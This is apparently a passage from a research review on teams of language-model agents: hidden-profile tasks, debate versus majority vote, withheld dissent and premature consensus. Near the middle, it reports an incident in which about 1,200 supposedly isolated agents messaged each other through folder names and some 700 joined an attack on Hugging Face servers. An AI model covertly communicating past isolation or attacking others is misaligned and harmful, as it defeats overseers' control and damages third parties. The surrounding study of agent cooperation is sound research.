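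Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks and adapted five from experiments on people. They selected the other 57 from 200 candidates written by the language model GPT-4.1. They kept a candidate only if single GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one agent's share. An agent can therefore rarely solve these tasks without learning facts from the others.

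The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time on average. When the facts were divided among agents, teams were right only 30.1% of the time after discussion. Discussion did help, because accuracy beforehand was between 8% and 22%, depending on the model. Models that did well alone did not reliably do well in teams.

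Li and colleagues also gave their own three tasks to groups of people:

| Share of correct answers | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts divided, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Facts divided, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| Everyone has all the facts | 60.4% | 73.3% |

People did worse than GPT-4.1 when they had every fact, but better when they had to get the facts from one another. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between people's starting score and their score with every fact, compared with only 31% for GPT-4.1.

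### What the agents fail to do

To find out why the teams failed, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways, using GPT-4.1 on three tasks:

| Change to the discussion | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Every agent must disclose all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |
| A "secretary" agent summarises each round | 10.0% |
| Agents learn that others may have different facts | 36.7% |
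| Agents receive an instruction to share everything | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents receives an instruction to dissent | 49.2% |

Once the agents had shared the facts, they nearly always reached the right answer, so they could reason well enough. They failed when they didn't mention those facts. The secretary didn't help because it could summarise only what the agents had already said.

Having one dissenter roughly doubled a team's accuracy, perhaps because the others could no longer agree at once, but teams with two or three dissenters did less well. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either. Accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and fell to 13.3% after 20.

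Larger teams seemed to gain less from talking. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in teams of three, 25 points in teams of four and less than one point in teams of seven. But teams of different sizes did different tasks, with only five tasks each for teams of five, six and seven, and teams of six gained more than teams of five. Differences between the tasks may therefore explain some of the decline.

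Newer models have since replaced GPT-4.1 and the others in this study. In October 2026, Imel, Charradi and colleagues ran the same 65 tasks on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model released the month before (*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, 2026). The model was right 89.7% of the time when given all the facts, but its teams' majority vote was right only 24.6% of the time. A separate agent that read the whole discussion was right 25.6% of the time, while one that saw only the question and the options was right 35.9% of the time. Reading the discussion lowered accuracy because it consisted mostly of arguments for the wrong answer.

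A text search found that agents stated their unshared facts in full only 1.7% of the time, though it would have missed paraphrases. The low rate may be partly because the instructions limited agents to one or two sentences and there were only two rounds. However, the 65 tasks contain 253 unshared facts for 253 agents, an average of one each, so most agents had room to state theirs. The model might also do better with step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers had turned off.

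### Three ways communication can fail

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, distinguish three reasons a team may fail to use its members' information. Its messages may be unable to carry the information needed for the decision, a sender may leave out relevant facts, or a receiver may misuse the facts it gets. The HiddenBench teams failed mainly because agents left out relevant facts.

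Teams can also fail when every agent reports honestly and accurately. In one of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the customer received. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that the order and the delivery match. The agents learn nothing from exchanging these probabilities, as with the two coins described earlier, but they can settle the question by telling each other the connector types.

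Chu and Shen measure how much information is lost when agents report only probabilities. They imagine two ideal forecasters, one who sees the agents' probabilities and one who sees all their facts. A forecaster who gave probability *p* to what actually happened gets a penalty of −log *p*, so certainty in the right answer costs nothing and a 50% forecast costs log 2, or about 0.69. The information lost is

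reporting loss = lowest average penalty from the probabilities − lowest average penalty from the facts

For the connectors, the loss is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69. For three sensors whose errors are independent, the loss is zero, because a forecaster can combine their probabilities exactly, as with the three doctors' odds described earlier. The calculation assumes that every agent works out its probability perfectly, so a better model could not reduce the loss.

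In a test with 60 combinations of orders and products, pooling the agents' probabilities gave the right answer 44 times, while passing on the specifications themselves gave it all 60 times. In nine further settings, the larger of two Qwen models lost almost exactly as much accuracy as the formula predicted.

Whether agents can send the relevant facts may depend on who speaks first. In Chu and Shen's lookup test, one agent has a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and another knows which entry the team needs. If the agent with the table speaks first, it has to send the whole table to be sure of including the right entry, and the larger table takes 64 bits. If the other agent speaks first, it can name the entry in that table in six bits and get a one-bit answer.

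The researchers limited messages to 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Teams that questioned the agent with the table before it sent any entries answered all 100 questions correctly. When that agent sent entries without knowing the question, teams got 74 right. They got all 100 right when it knew the question from the start. Asking first no longer mattered when a compact code let the whole table fit into one message.

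Compact messages can be harder to use, though. With a coded table of 1,024 entries, the receiving agent had everything it needed but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when the researchers let it reason for longer. The models were fairly small and the problems artificial, so stronger models may have different error rates. They would still be subject to the reporting loss, which depends only on what the messages contain.

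### Facts scattered through real documents

*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a set of team decision problems and shows that agents also struggle when nobody has arranged the facts to mislead them. The problems come from 12 collections of material such as contracts, company filings, medical papers and software code.

For each problem, the researchers identified the facts that the decision depends on. In a payroll tax problem, one such fact is that a worker called George received $5,012. To find these facts, they collected passages that seemed to support the known answer, then used language models to check that the passages together were enough to support it and that each one was necessary.

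The researchers compared three arrangements using eight models. In the first, one agent received all the necessary facts. In the second, several agents received one fact each, and a coordinating agent questioned them one at a time and then decided. In the third, the agents had to find their facts in excerpts from documents.

Dividing the facts among the agents lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points, and making the agents find the facts lowered it by another 19.9. Poor teamwork explains only part of the second loss, since an agent working alone may also overlook a fact in a long document.

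Teams of AI agents can fail to pool what they know partly because of how a coordinator questions them. On 59 finance problems, teams did better when agents took turns commenting on the whole problem than when a coordinator questioned them. The gap was 17.8 points when each agent held one necessary fact, and 31.4 points when one agent held all but one of the facts. The coordinator nearly always called on that agent, but often asked too narrow a question to bring out everything the agent knew. When a simple invitation to contribute replaced the questions, the gap was no longer wider when one agent held most of the facts.

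In Chu and Shen's lookup test, by contrast, asking first helped because the asking agent knew which entry it needed. A coordinator that doesn't know what information the other agents have can easily ask for too little.

Teams also did worse when their messages had to be very short. On two sets of legal problems, raising GPT-5.5's message limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased its success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising it to 256 tokens gave no further gain.

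### When silencing some agents helps

Agents that hold none of the facts needed to solve a problem can do harm by speaking. Park and colleagues showed this with 44 tax problems in which one agent held all but one of the necessary facts and some agents held none, only other excerpts from the source documents. All the agents sent their messages at the same time.

When the agent making the final decision saw all the messages, it was right 21.2% of the time. The researchers then deleted the messages from agents that held no necessary facts, kept the rest word for word, and asked for a new decision. Accuracy rose to 68.9%. When those agents had received no documents, deleting their messages made no reliable difference.

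The deciding agent had received the necessary facts from the other agents in both cases, so it had failed to use them well. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra messages contradicted those facts or only made them harder to notice. It also doesn't give a real team a rule for whom to silence, because the researchers knew in advance who held the necessary facts.

### Training agents on the team's results

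Developers mostly train language models to do well on their own, so Park and colleagues tried training them as teams. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. GPT-5.5 scored only the final decision, so agents got no credit for speaking or asking questions.

In one experiment, copies of a small Qwen model worked in teams to solve finance problems and chose who would speak next. The test used teams of four on 40 problems kept out of training, while training on other problems from the same collection had mostly used teams of two or three. Training raised the average test score from 25.5% to 40.8% and the share of teams in which every agent spoke from 62.5% to 82.5%.

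Training improved the teams' discussions more than their final decisions. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave discussions by trained and untrained teams to both the trained and untrained versions of the model, and had each version make the final decision. On 40 other problems, using the trained team's discussion raised the score by about 7 points, whichever version decided. Using the trained version to decide made no reliable difference.

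But more participation did not always bring out more of the necessary facts. On the 40 problems kept out of the training, the share of these facts that agents mentioned did not reliably increase. The trained teams also reached a final decision more often, which may explain some of their higher score.

In a second experiment, researchers trained a coordinator and the agents it questioned on contract problems. The coordinator learned to question every agent, and the team's score rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. However, the researchers measured this gain on the same problems they used to choose the best version of the model. On 26 problems about merger agreements, which it had not trained on, the coordinator still questioned every agent, but the team's score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

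### Exchanging data without reaching the answer

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can compute with data they have exchanged. The researchers divided the data for 30 computing tasks among teams of two to 100 agents. One of the easiest tasks is finding the largest number, since each agent only has to report the largest it holds. Sorting all the numbers is one of the hardest, since every agent may need data from every other agent.

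On the easiest tasks, teams using DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 62% of the time, although 88% of agents' answers were at least close to correct. An agent can get close to the right total or maximum while missing some of the data, so this gap doesn't quite support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that agents had nearly all the information but failed to combine it.

The records of what agents sent are better evidence. The researchers classified about 300 runs, of which roughly half succeeded. In 112 runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of the others. For example, one agent in a team of 100 answered after contacting only 28. In 90 runs the agents did not agree, and in 86 an agent received all the data and still calculated wrongly. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

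Larger teams did worse, but so did a single agent that received all of a larger team's data, because the total amount of data grew with the team. These are the success rates for GPT-OSS-120B:

| Team size | Easiest tasks: one agent | Easiest tasks: team | Hardest tasks: one agent | Hardest tasks: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
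| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |

The team's disadvantage was larger on the hardest tasks. On the easiest ones, agents often sent everything to one agent without being told to, which is an efficient way to find a maximum. On the hardest ones, an agent that collected the data this way had more than it could handle. None of the three models in the study is recent, and newer ones may calculate more reliably.

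### False information that everyone sees

In HiddenBench, the shared facts are misleading but true. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, studied what happens when some of the information is false. They divided true facts about a patient or a disaster between a description that every agent saw and several agents' private evidence. Then they added false facts to either the shared description or one agent's private evidence.

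They scored the team's answer to a question and also the record of facts that the team ended up with. The record scored higher for keeping true facts and leaving out false ones. The following results are for GPT-4o, on medical questions that require some of the private evidence:

| Information | Score of the team's record | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| All true, with nothing divided | 0.89 | 91.0% |
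| All true, but divided among agents | 0.58 | 79.7% |
| Divided, with false facts in one agent's evidence | 0.56 | 71.4% |
| Divided, with false facts in the shared description | 0.30 | 67.1% |
| Divided, with false facts in both | 0.29 | 62.7% |

Once the facts were divided, false facts in the shared description did the most additional damage, especially to the record. The scoring may explain part of this, since a team that copies the shared description into its record also copies the false facts. The researchers also created the two kinds of false facts in different ways, so the comparison does not show that a given false fact does more harm when everyone sees it. The difference in correct answers was only about four points.

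A team can answer a question correctly and still leave false facts in its record, if the answer doesn't depend on them. Wan and colleagues took 100 medical cases in which this had happened and asked for a broader plan covering diagnosis and treatment. In 43 of them, the plan conflicted with one based on the true facts. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the team's record is safe to use for other tasks.

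Teams also did better if agents discussed their private evidence before seeing the shared description, when that description contained false facts. Agents that see a false description first are influenced by it before they can compare their evidence. Seeing an accurate description early brought little benefit.

### When agents share without being told

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 recent models would share information without being asked. Five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of eight unknown mathematical functions. Each copy could test only a few inputs per function and was scored only on its own predictions. The instructions mentioned a message board, but not the other copies.

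In the main comparison, each of the five agents had the same eight functions and could test each function eight times. By pooling their results, they could have had up to 40 tests of each function instead of eight.

Models that did better alone tended to post more, with some exceptions. GPT-6 Astra's agents posted about 35 messages per run and Gemini 4 Argon's about 29, while Claude Fable 5.1's posted about five and Claude Opus 5.5's none. Only Argon, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gained much from the message board. Argon's score rose from 0.63 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average scores about 0.5. Sol and Astra each gained about 0.1.

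Agents' posts helped only if they came early enough for others to use. Fable's agents often worked alone and then posted a summary that nobody read. In one run, Argon's agents asked one another to hold back their tests until they had a plan, then divided the tests among themselves. Astra's agents, working on the same problems, didn't share results until they had used seven of their eight tests.

Eichhorn and colleagues compared this behaviour with theories of how people learn from one another, which predict that people rely more on others when the others' information is relevant and when learning alone is difficult. All four models that posted in this part of the study posted more when the agents had functions in common. Sol's agents kept posting once they discovered that their functions matched, but posted much less after reading a first message if they had none in common.

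The results fit the prediction about cost less well. Agents generally posted little when they could make 32 tests, as the theory predicts. But Sol's and Astra's agents posted less with four tests, when they needed help most, than with eight or 16. With four tests, they often made general requests for advice and didn't notice that they were working on the same functions.

Some agents also shared information without a message board. In another experiment, the researchers removed the board and left a note from a fictitious agent in a shared folder, asking for data. Sol's and Astra's agents wrote messages in the folder in every run with four or eight tests. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate.

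Developers may not want this kind of cooperation. Eichhorn and colleagues designed the experiment after an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages through folder names, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These results don't show that the newest models would solve hidden profiles. An agent with too few tests can tell that it needs more data and that another agent's results for the same function would help. But an agent in HiddenBench already has facts that seem to settle the question, so it has less reason to ask what the others know.

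### Are the causes the same as in people?

Groups of people and teams of AI agents both tend to choose the option that the shared facts favour, but some of the causes of this tendency in people don't seem to apply to agents.

Forgetting can explain why human groups fail to pool what they know, but it doesn't explain why the AI agents in HiddenBench fail. Lightle's participants stopped failing once they could keep their information sheets, while HiddenBench agents still fail with their facts in front of them throughout.

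Groups can also choose wrongly because their members stick to their first choices. Most of Faulmüller's participants who first chose based on a misleading list of facts still chose wrongly after reading all the facts. GPT-4.1's agents also voted before their discussion, nearly always wrongly, but nearly all were right once every agent had disclosed everything it knew. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but it suggests that sharing all the facts would help these agents more than it helps people.

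Agents may resemble people more closely in agreeing too soon. Li and colleagues describe weaker models accepting another agent's suggestion before anyone had mentioned the unshared facts. They suggest that training rewards models for agreeable, fluent answers and gives them little reason to probe for missing information. People may also go along with a group because they want approval, but an agent's agreement is not evidence that it wants approval too. Agents can also withhold disagreement. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) examines this by asking agents for separate private and public answers.

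Both people and agents can give too much weight to facts that many members hold. Imel and colleagues gave a deciding agent a list of all the facts, each labeled with the agents that had stated it. In tasks where the useful facts were unshared and the misleading ones shared, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right 72.8% of the time with the labels and 97.2% without them. The labels added no evidence, because the researchers had given the shared facts to every agent.

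This looks like the common knowledge effect, but the cause is different. In Gigone and Hastie's groups, shared facts counted for more because they had already shaped several members' opinions. Here, the deciding agent had no earlier opinion and took no part in the discussion, so the effect came from the labels alone. But when the shared facts were useful and the unshared ones misleading, removing the labels made a smaller Qwen model do about 11 points worse.

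## When does discussion among AI agents beat a vote on their separate answers?

Discussion beats a vote mainly when agents hold different evidence and share it, or when an agent with the right answer can convince the rest. If copies of one model all have the same information, a vote usually does about as well as a discussion and uses much less compute. Discussion can also do worse, because agents tend to agree before anyone corrects a mistake most of them share.

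### How a debate works

In the usual form of multi-agent debate, several agents first answer a question separately. Each is then shown the others' answers and reasoning and asked to use them to update its own answer. All the agents revise at the same time, possibly for several rounds. The majority answer at the end becomes the team's answer.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two agents calculate the number of gems in a chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. The other arrived at 225 by trial and error. After reading the correct solution, it accepted the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round, it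 answered 595.

Their experiments with copies of an early ChatGPT model made debate popular:

| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Vote among three agents | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate among three agents | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Debate beat the vote by nearly 13 points in arithmetic, much more than the margin of error, but its four-point lead in school mathematics could be chance. In some debates every agent began with a wrong answer and the team still found the right one, which a vote on first answers cannot do. However, debate also used more computation than the vote, since each agent answered more than once and read the others' solutions. Du and colleagues also noticed that the agents were rather "agreeable", and that telling them to rely more on their own solutions led to longer debates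 and better answers.

### A vote on the same first answers

Every debate begins with separate answers, so anyone who runs one can also take a vote before the agents read each other's answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two methods using teams of five copies of a small Qwen or Llama model on seven sets of questions. On average over the 14 combinations of model and question set, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, a two-round debate 71.5%, and a vote on the five first answers 74.7%.

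Debate seems to improve accuracy by 4.5 points over a single run, but it scores about three points lower than the vote. Roughly two thirds of that shortfall comes from simple arithmetic, where the Qwen agents' vote was right 99% of the time and their debate 76%. On the other six sets of questions, the vote led by only about one point.

Longer debates did not help, as the average after five rounds was 69.1%, lower than after two. When Choi and colleagues tried a larger Qwen model on two of the sets, debate and voting scored almost the same. When the agents were given different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored one or two points higher than voting on medical questions but much lower on school mathematics.

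### Why reading other answers may not help

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which agents only count answers. For example, each agent's belief might be an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, so it is right 60% of the time. It then sees all five agents' answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. On average three of the five answers are right, so the urn then holds an average of six right balls out of ten, still 60%.

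A particular debate can raise or lower each agent's chance of being right. If four of the first answers are right, the chance rises to 70%, and if only one is, it falls to 40%. But the expected chance after any round is the same as before it. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

In this example, a vote on the five agents' separate answers is right 68.3% of the time, but a vote on their revised answers after one round of debate is right only 66.7% of the time. Each agent is still right 60% of the time after the debate. The vote gets worse because all five have updated on the same sample of answers, which makes them more likely to be wrong together.

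The proof assumes that a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one. This is false for some groups, such as people solving the Wason card task, who find valid arguments more persuasive than invalid ones. The theorem therefore describes what happens if arguments make no difference, and only experiments can show whether they do. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if agents weight answers by a confidence score that tends to be higher for right answers.

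Choi and colleagues also tried to keep agents from abandoning right answers. When they fixed an agent's answer as soon as it was right, the Qwen teams gained more than 11 points in three-round debates, but this requires knowing the right answer. In a practical substitute, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised the average for two-round debates from 73.3% to 76.3%, still just below the vote's 76.9%.

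### Counting the extra computation

A team that debates for several rounds produces many answers, so comparing it with a single answer mixes the effect of talking with the effect of extra computation. With this in mind, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies covering 516 multi-agent setups, including debates and teams with a coordinating agent.

In 123 comparisons, the audit could test a team that had beaten a single answer against several separate answers combined. The team's lead disappeared in 53 of them. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines that combined several answers or had a matched budget. Eight studies had such baselines, and teams were less accurate on average in all eight, though only by 0.7 points in a study that gave both sides the same number of reasoning tokens. In a ninth study, which matched costs only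 roughly, teams were two points better.

These results do not show how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, one study supplied 180 of the 516 setups, and the averages mix many kinds of team and task. The more dependable lesson is that when a team beats a single answer, this is weak evidence that discussion helped.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then ran a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. On 250 difficult multiple-choice questions, five agents debated for three rounds and were right 56.7% of the time. A vote among 16 separate answers was right 58.1% of the time and used about 30% fewer tokens. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with debate being up to 3.5 points better.

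In a placebo condition, agents read messages about other questions. These teams scored 55.0%, so relevant messages added little, if anything. But after a debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately. Someone who took unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled far more often after a debate.

A second task was a hidden profile with four candidates. All five agents saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Six other criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them.

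| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Vote among 30 agents that each saw part of the evidence | 1.0% |
| Vote among five such agents | 7.7% |
| Debate among five such agents | 18.2% |
| The same debate with messages from other problems | 24.8% |
| Random choice | 25.0% |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |

Debate clearly beat the votes, as we would expect when agents hold different evidence. Adding voters made the vote worse, because nearly all of them had been misled in the same way. But debate did worse than guessing. In 94% of the problems, at least one agent left out at least one of its two unshared criteria. When an agent and its four peers all favoured the wrong candidate, it changed its answer 4% of the time in a real debate and 63% of the time when it read irrelevant messages. The irrelevant messages probably did better only because they moved agents off the wrong candidate and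 towards a random guess.

### Messages that add no evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that when all agents hold the same evidence, nothing they write can add to it. Let *Y* be the right answer, *S* what every agent sees, *X*₁ to *X*ₖ what each agent sees in addition, and *H* the whole record of the discussion. Then

I(*Y*; *H* | *S*) ≤ I(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ | *S*)

The left side is the mutual information between the discussion and the answer. It measures how much reading *H* would reduce the uncertainty of someone who already knows *S* and reasons perfectly. The inequality holds because agents compose their messages only from what they have seen and from random choices unrelated to the answer. If no agent has any useful evidence of its own, the right side is zero, so the left side is too.

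Real agents do not reason perfectly. Suppose a team has to say whether 391 is a prime number, and one agent writes that 391 is 17 times 23. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from this, since it follows from the rules of arithmetic. But an agent that had only tried dividing by 3 and 7 can now correct its answer. Discussion can therefore help as extra computation even when it adds no evidence, so the proof does not imply that a vote must beat a debate. It does imply that a debate among agents with the same evidence should be compared with other uses of the same computation, such as more separate answers or longer reasoning.

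The proof also assumes that no outside information enters the discussion. If an agent runs the team's program and reports that it crashed, that report is new evidence. A fair comparison would let the single agent run the program too. Different models may also have learned different facts in training, so some agents may have evidence that others lack.

### When a round of discussion lowers accuracy

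Whether discussion makes individual agents more accurate depends on how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Let *p* be the share of agents that are right before a round. Suppose that the round turns a wrong agent right with probability *g* and a right agent wrong with probability *h*. The share of right agents changes by

(1 − *p*)*g* − *ph*

This is negative, so the round lowers accuracy, when

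*p* > *g* / (*g* + *h*)

For example, suppose *g* is 0.3 and *h* is 0.1, so that discussion is three times as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a right one. The threshold is then 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If 60% of the agents start out right, one round corrects 12% of the team and misleads 6%, so accuracy rises to 66%. If 90% start out right, one round corrects 3% and misleads 9%, so accuracy falls to 84%. Further rounds bring both teams closer to 75%. The same kind of discussion that helps a weak model can therefore harm a strong one.

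As with the shared market report, a round of discussion can make every agent more accurate and still make the team less accurate. In the urn example, the vote on separate answers was right 68% of the time. If discussion raised each agent's accuracy from 60% to 66% but made all five give the same answer, the team would be right only 66% of the time.

The calculation treats *g* and *h* as fixed, but in a real debate they depend on how many peers are right and how well they argue. They can also depend on which models are on the team. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that adding a weaker model to a debate with a stronger one could produce worse results than no discussion.

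Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, studied pairs of different models that had to decide whether an AI system's response contained an error. The two models often failed on different responses. If each pair had always followed whichever model was right, it would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than its better member. But when the two tried to reach a consensus, they scored close to the average of their separate results, because the stronger model gave up correct judgments.

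The pairs did better when they were instructed to supply missing evidence and a judge then read the whole exchange, including the disagreements. On average, they beat the better of the two models working alone, and they also beat votes among a single model's answers on the same token budget. The audit's negative averages therefore do not apply to every form of discussion.

### A model of withheld dissent

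Agents that have the right answer can't correct the others if they don't state it. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) work out how much withholding a team can tolerate when most of its agents start out wrong. Their model has two possible answers, one right and one wrong. In each round, every agent sees what several others stated in the previous round and follows these rules:

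- If most of the others agree with its private answer, it states that answer.
- If most disagree, it withholds with probability *c* and states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer privately with probability *a*.
- If it does not withhold, it states its own answer.
- An agent that has stated its own answer may reconsider. The probability is ρ times the share of others who disagree with it. It then settles on the right answer with probability *r*.

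Suppose nearly all agents are wrong, so each correct one faces a wrong majority. A correct agent goes along with the majority with probability *c*, and if it does, it gives up its answer with probability *a*. Withholding therefore loses the team a fraction *ca* of its correct agents.

With probability 1 − *c*, the correct agent speaks up. Since everyone disagrees with it, it may reconsider and end up wrong, with probability ρ(1 − *r*). But its statement also makes wrong agents reconsider. If *q* agents see the statement, each of them sees one dissenter in *q* and reconsiders with probability ρ/*q*, so the statement wins over an average of ρ*r* agents. The net gain for each correct agent that speaks up is

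γ = ρ*r* − ρ(1 − *r*) = ρ(2*r* − 1)

The correct minority grows if (1 − *c*)γ is greater than *ca*, which is the same as

*c* < *c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*)

If ρ is 1 and *r* is 0.8, then γ is 0.6. With *a* at 0.5, the critical rate *c*\* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. At a withholding rate of 0.3, for each correct agent, speaking up adds 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 correct agents and withholding removes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the correct minority grows. At a rate of 0.8, the gain is 0.12 and the loss is 0.40, so the minority dies out. Above the critical rate, the team can end up right only if enough of its agents start out right.

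If agents never adopted the answers they stated insincerely, *a* would be zero and *c*\* would be 1. So in the model, a team gets stuck because agents come to accept answers they gave to fit in.

### Testing the model on real agents

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models, mostly on hidden profiles. In each of three rounds, each agent gave a public answer and could share one of its private facts. The researchers also asked each agent separately for its private answer and told it that nobody would see the reply. They do not claim that this reply shows what a model really believes.

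In one task, a panel of five agents chose between two job candidates by counting positive findings. The shared briefing had three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical agent also held one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so it counted four findings to three and chose the weaker candidate. Some agents had enough extra findings to choose correctly alone.

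Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly even if everyone disagreed, and more when told that the team valued agreement. The further a team's withholding rate was above its own critical rate, the less its discussion improved on a vote on the agents' first answers. This pattern appeared on both HiddenBench and a set of medical diagnoses, but there was no clear pattern on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions.

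To test whether withholding private answers causes the loss, the researchers replaced the public answers of agents running on four of the models. When every agent had to state the majority's answer, discussion gained almost nothing. When every agent had to state its private answer, only teams of GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the four models, gained more than usual. The other three models' public and private answers already matched.

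For those three models, then, hidden disagreement was not the main obstacle. The study's withholding rate also counts more than withholding. It includes every time an agent states the majority's answer after privately giving a different one in the previous round, even if the agent's private answer has since changed too, perhaps because it saw good evidence.

### Why reasoning models gained less

Models that reason step by step before answering withheld less often than the others but gained less from discussion. When they stated the majority's answer, their private answer usually changed to match, which makes *a* large and lowers the critical rate. Turning reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting, increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested this way.

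Reasoning models also chose to share evidence that supported their own answer. An agent on the hiring panel that preferred the weaker candidate would tend to share its one finding for that candidate and withhold its two findings for the stronger one. GPT-4o-mini's teams more often shared enough evidence to identify the right candidate, but they used it less well than reasoning models did.

These agents could post only an answer and one fact per round, without explanation, so the experiment does not show that reasoning is a handicap in debates where agents exchange arguments. A reasoning model might also be the better choice for a team whose members all have every fact.

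The model of withheld dissent ranks teams better than it predicts their results. It underestimates how often a team recovers from a wrong majority, because real teams recover when members share private facts, which the model doesn't include. On MuSiQue, discussion turned more right answers wrong than wrong ones right, which puts the critical rate at zero, but teams still gained a little. One reason is that agents wrote answers in their own words, so the wrong answers were too varied to form a majority. The model also assumes that agents always reconsider in proportion to the disagreement they see, but they did so in only a minority of the test conditions.

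### Agreeing too soon

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for such failures in the records of 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. The tasks included medical and financial questions and programming, and the agents ran on models with publicly available weights. Language models labelled the errors in each record, and three people checked a sample of 200. The researchers compared the failed debates with 500 successful ones:

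| Error | Failed debates | Successful debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Premature consensus | 71% | 20% |
| A wrong framing that persisted | 60% | 8% |

Reasoning mistakes were equally common in both groups, so failed debates differed mainly in whether the agents corrected those mistakes. The last row is weaker evidence, since agents that keep a wrong framing to the end will rarely give a right answer. Premature consensus often set in during the second round, when agents first read one another's answers. After that, agents were more likely to ignore corrections and tool results.

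Increasing team size from three agents to seven did not reliably reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority. Letting agents look up documents helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of multi-step questions. This fits the proof above, because the documents gave the agents evidence that discussion alone could not.

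Agents also seem to agree more than human groups do. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason card task in text chats and replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's first answer. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in either its chat mode or its reasoning mode.

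Human agreement is hard to measure because about a fifth of the people never wrote anything. If each silent member's last recorded choice is counted, only 24% of the human groups ended in full agreement. Among the 45 groups where everyone wrote something, 51.1% did. Agents standing in for those 45 groups reached full agreement 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. On the original puzzle, 84% of reasoning-mode groups agreed on the right cards and 12% agreed on wrong ones. Shao then replaced the familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic the same. The groups still agreed almost every time, but 24.7% agreed on the right cards and 74.0% on wrong ones.

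Conformity explains only part of this. When Shao hid the other agents' messages, full agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so those agents had mostly been following one another. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%. Those agents reached the same answer without contact, as we would expect from copies of one model with strongly correlated errors. Making agents in such a team speak up would not help much, because few of them have a different answer to state.

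### Conventions and facts

Following the majority can be useful. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (2026), studied agents choosing between two options with no reason to prefer either. Each agent started with a random option. The researchers then picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's current choice and let it choose again.

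Let *m* be the lead of the first option, from −1 when nobody favours it to 1 when everyone does. For nearly all of the models, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

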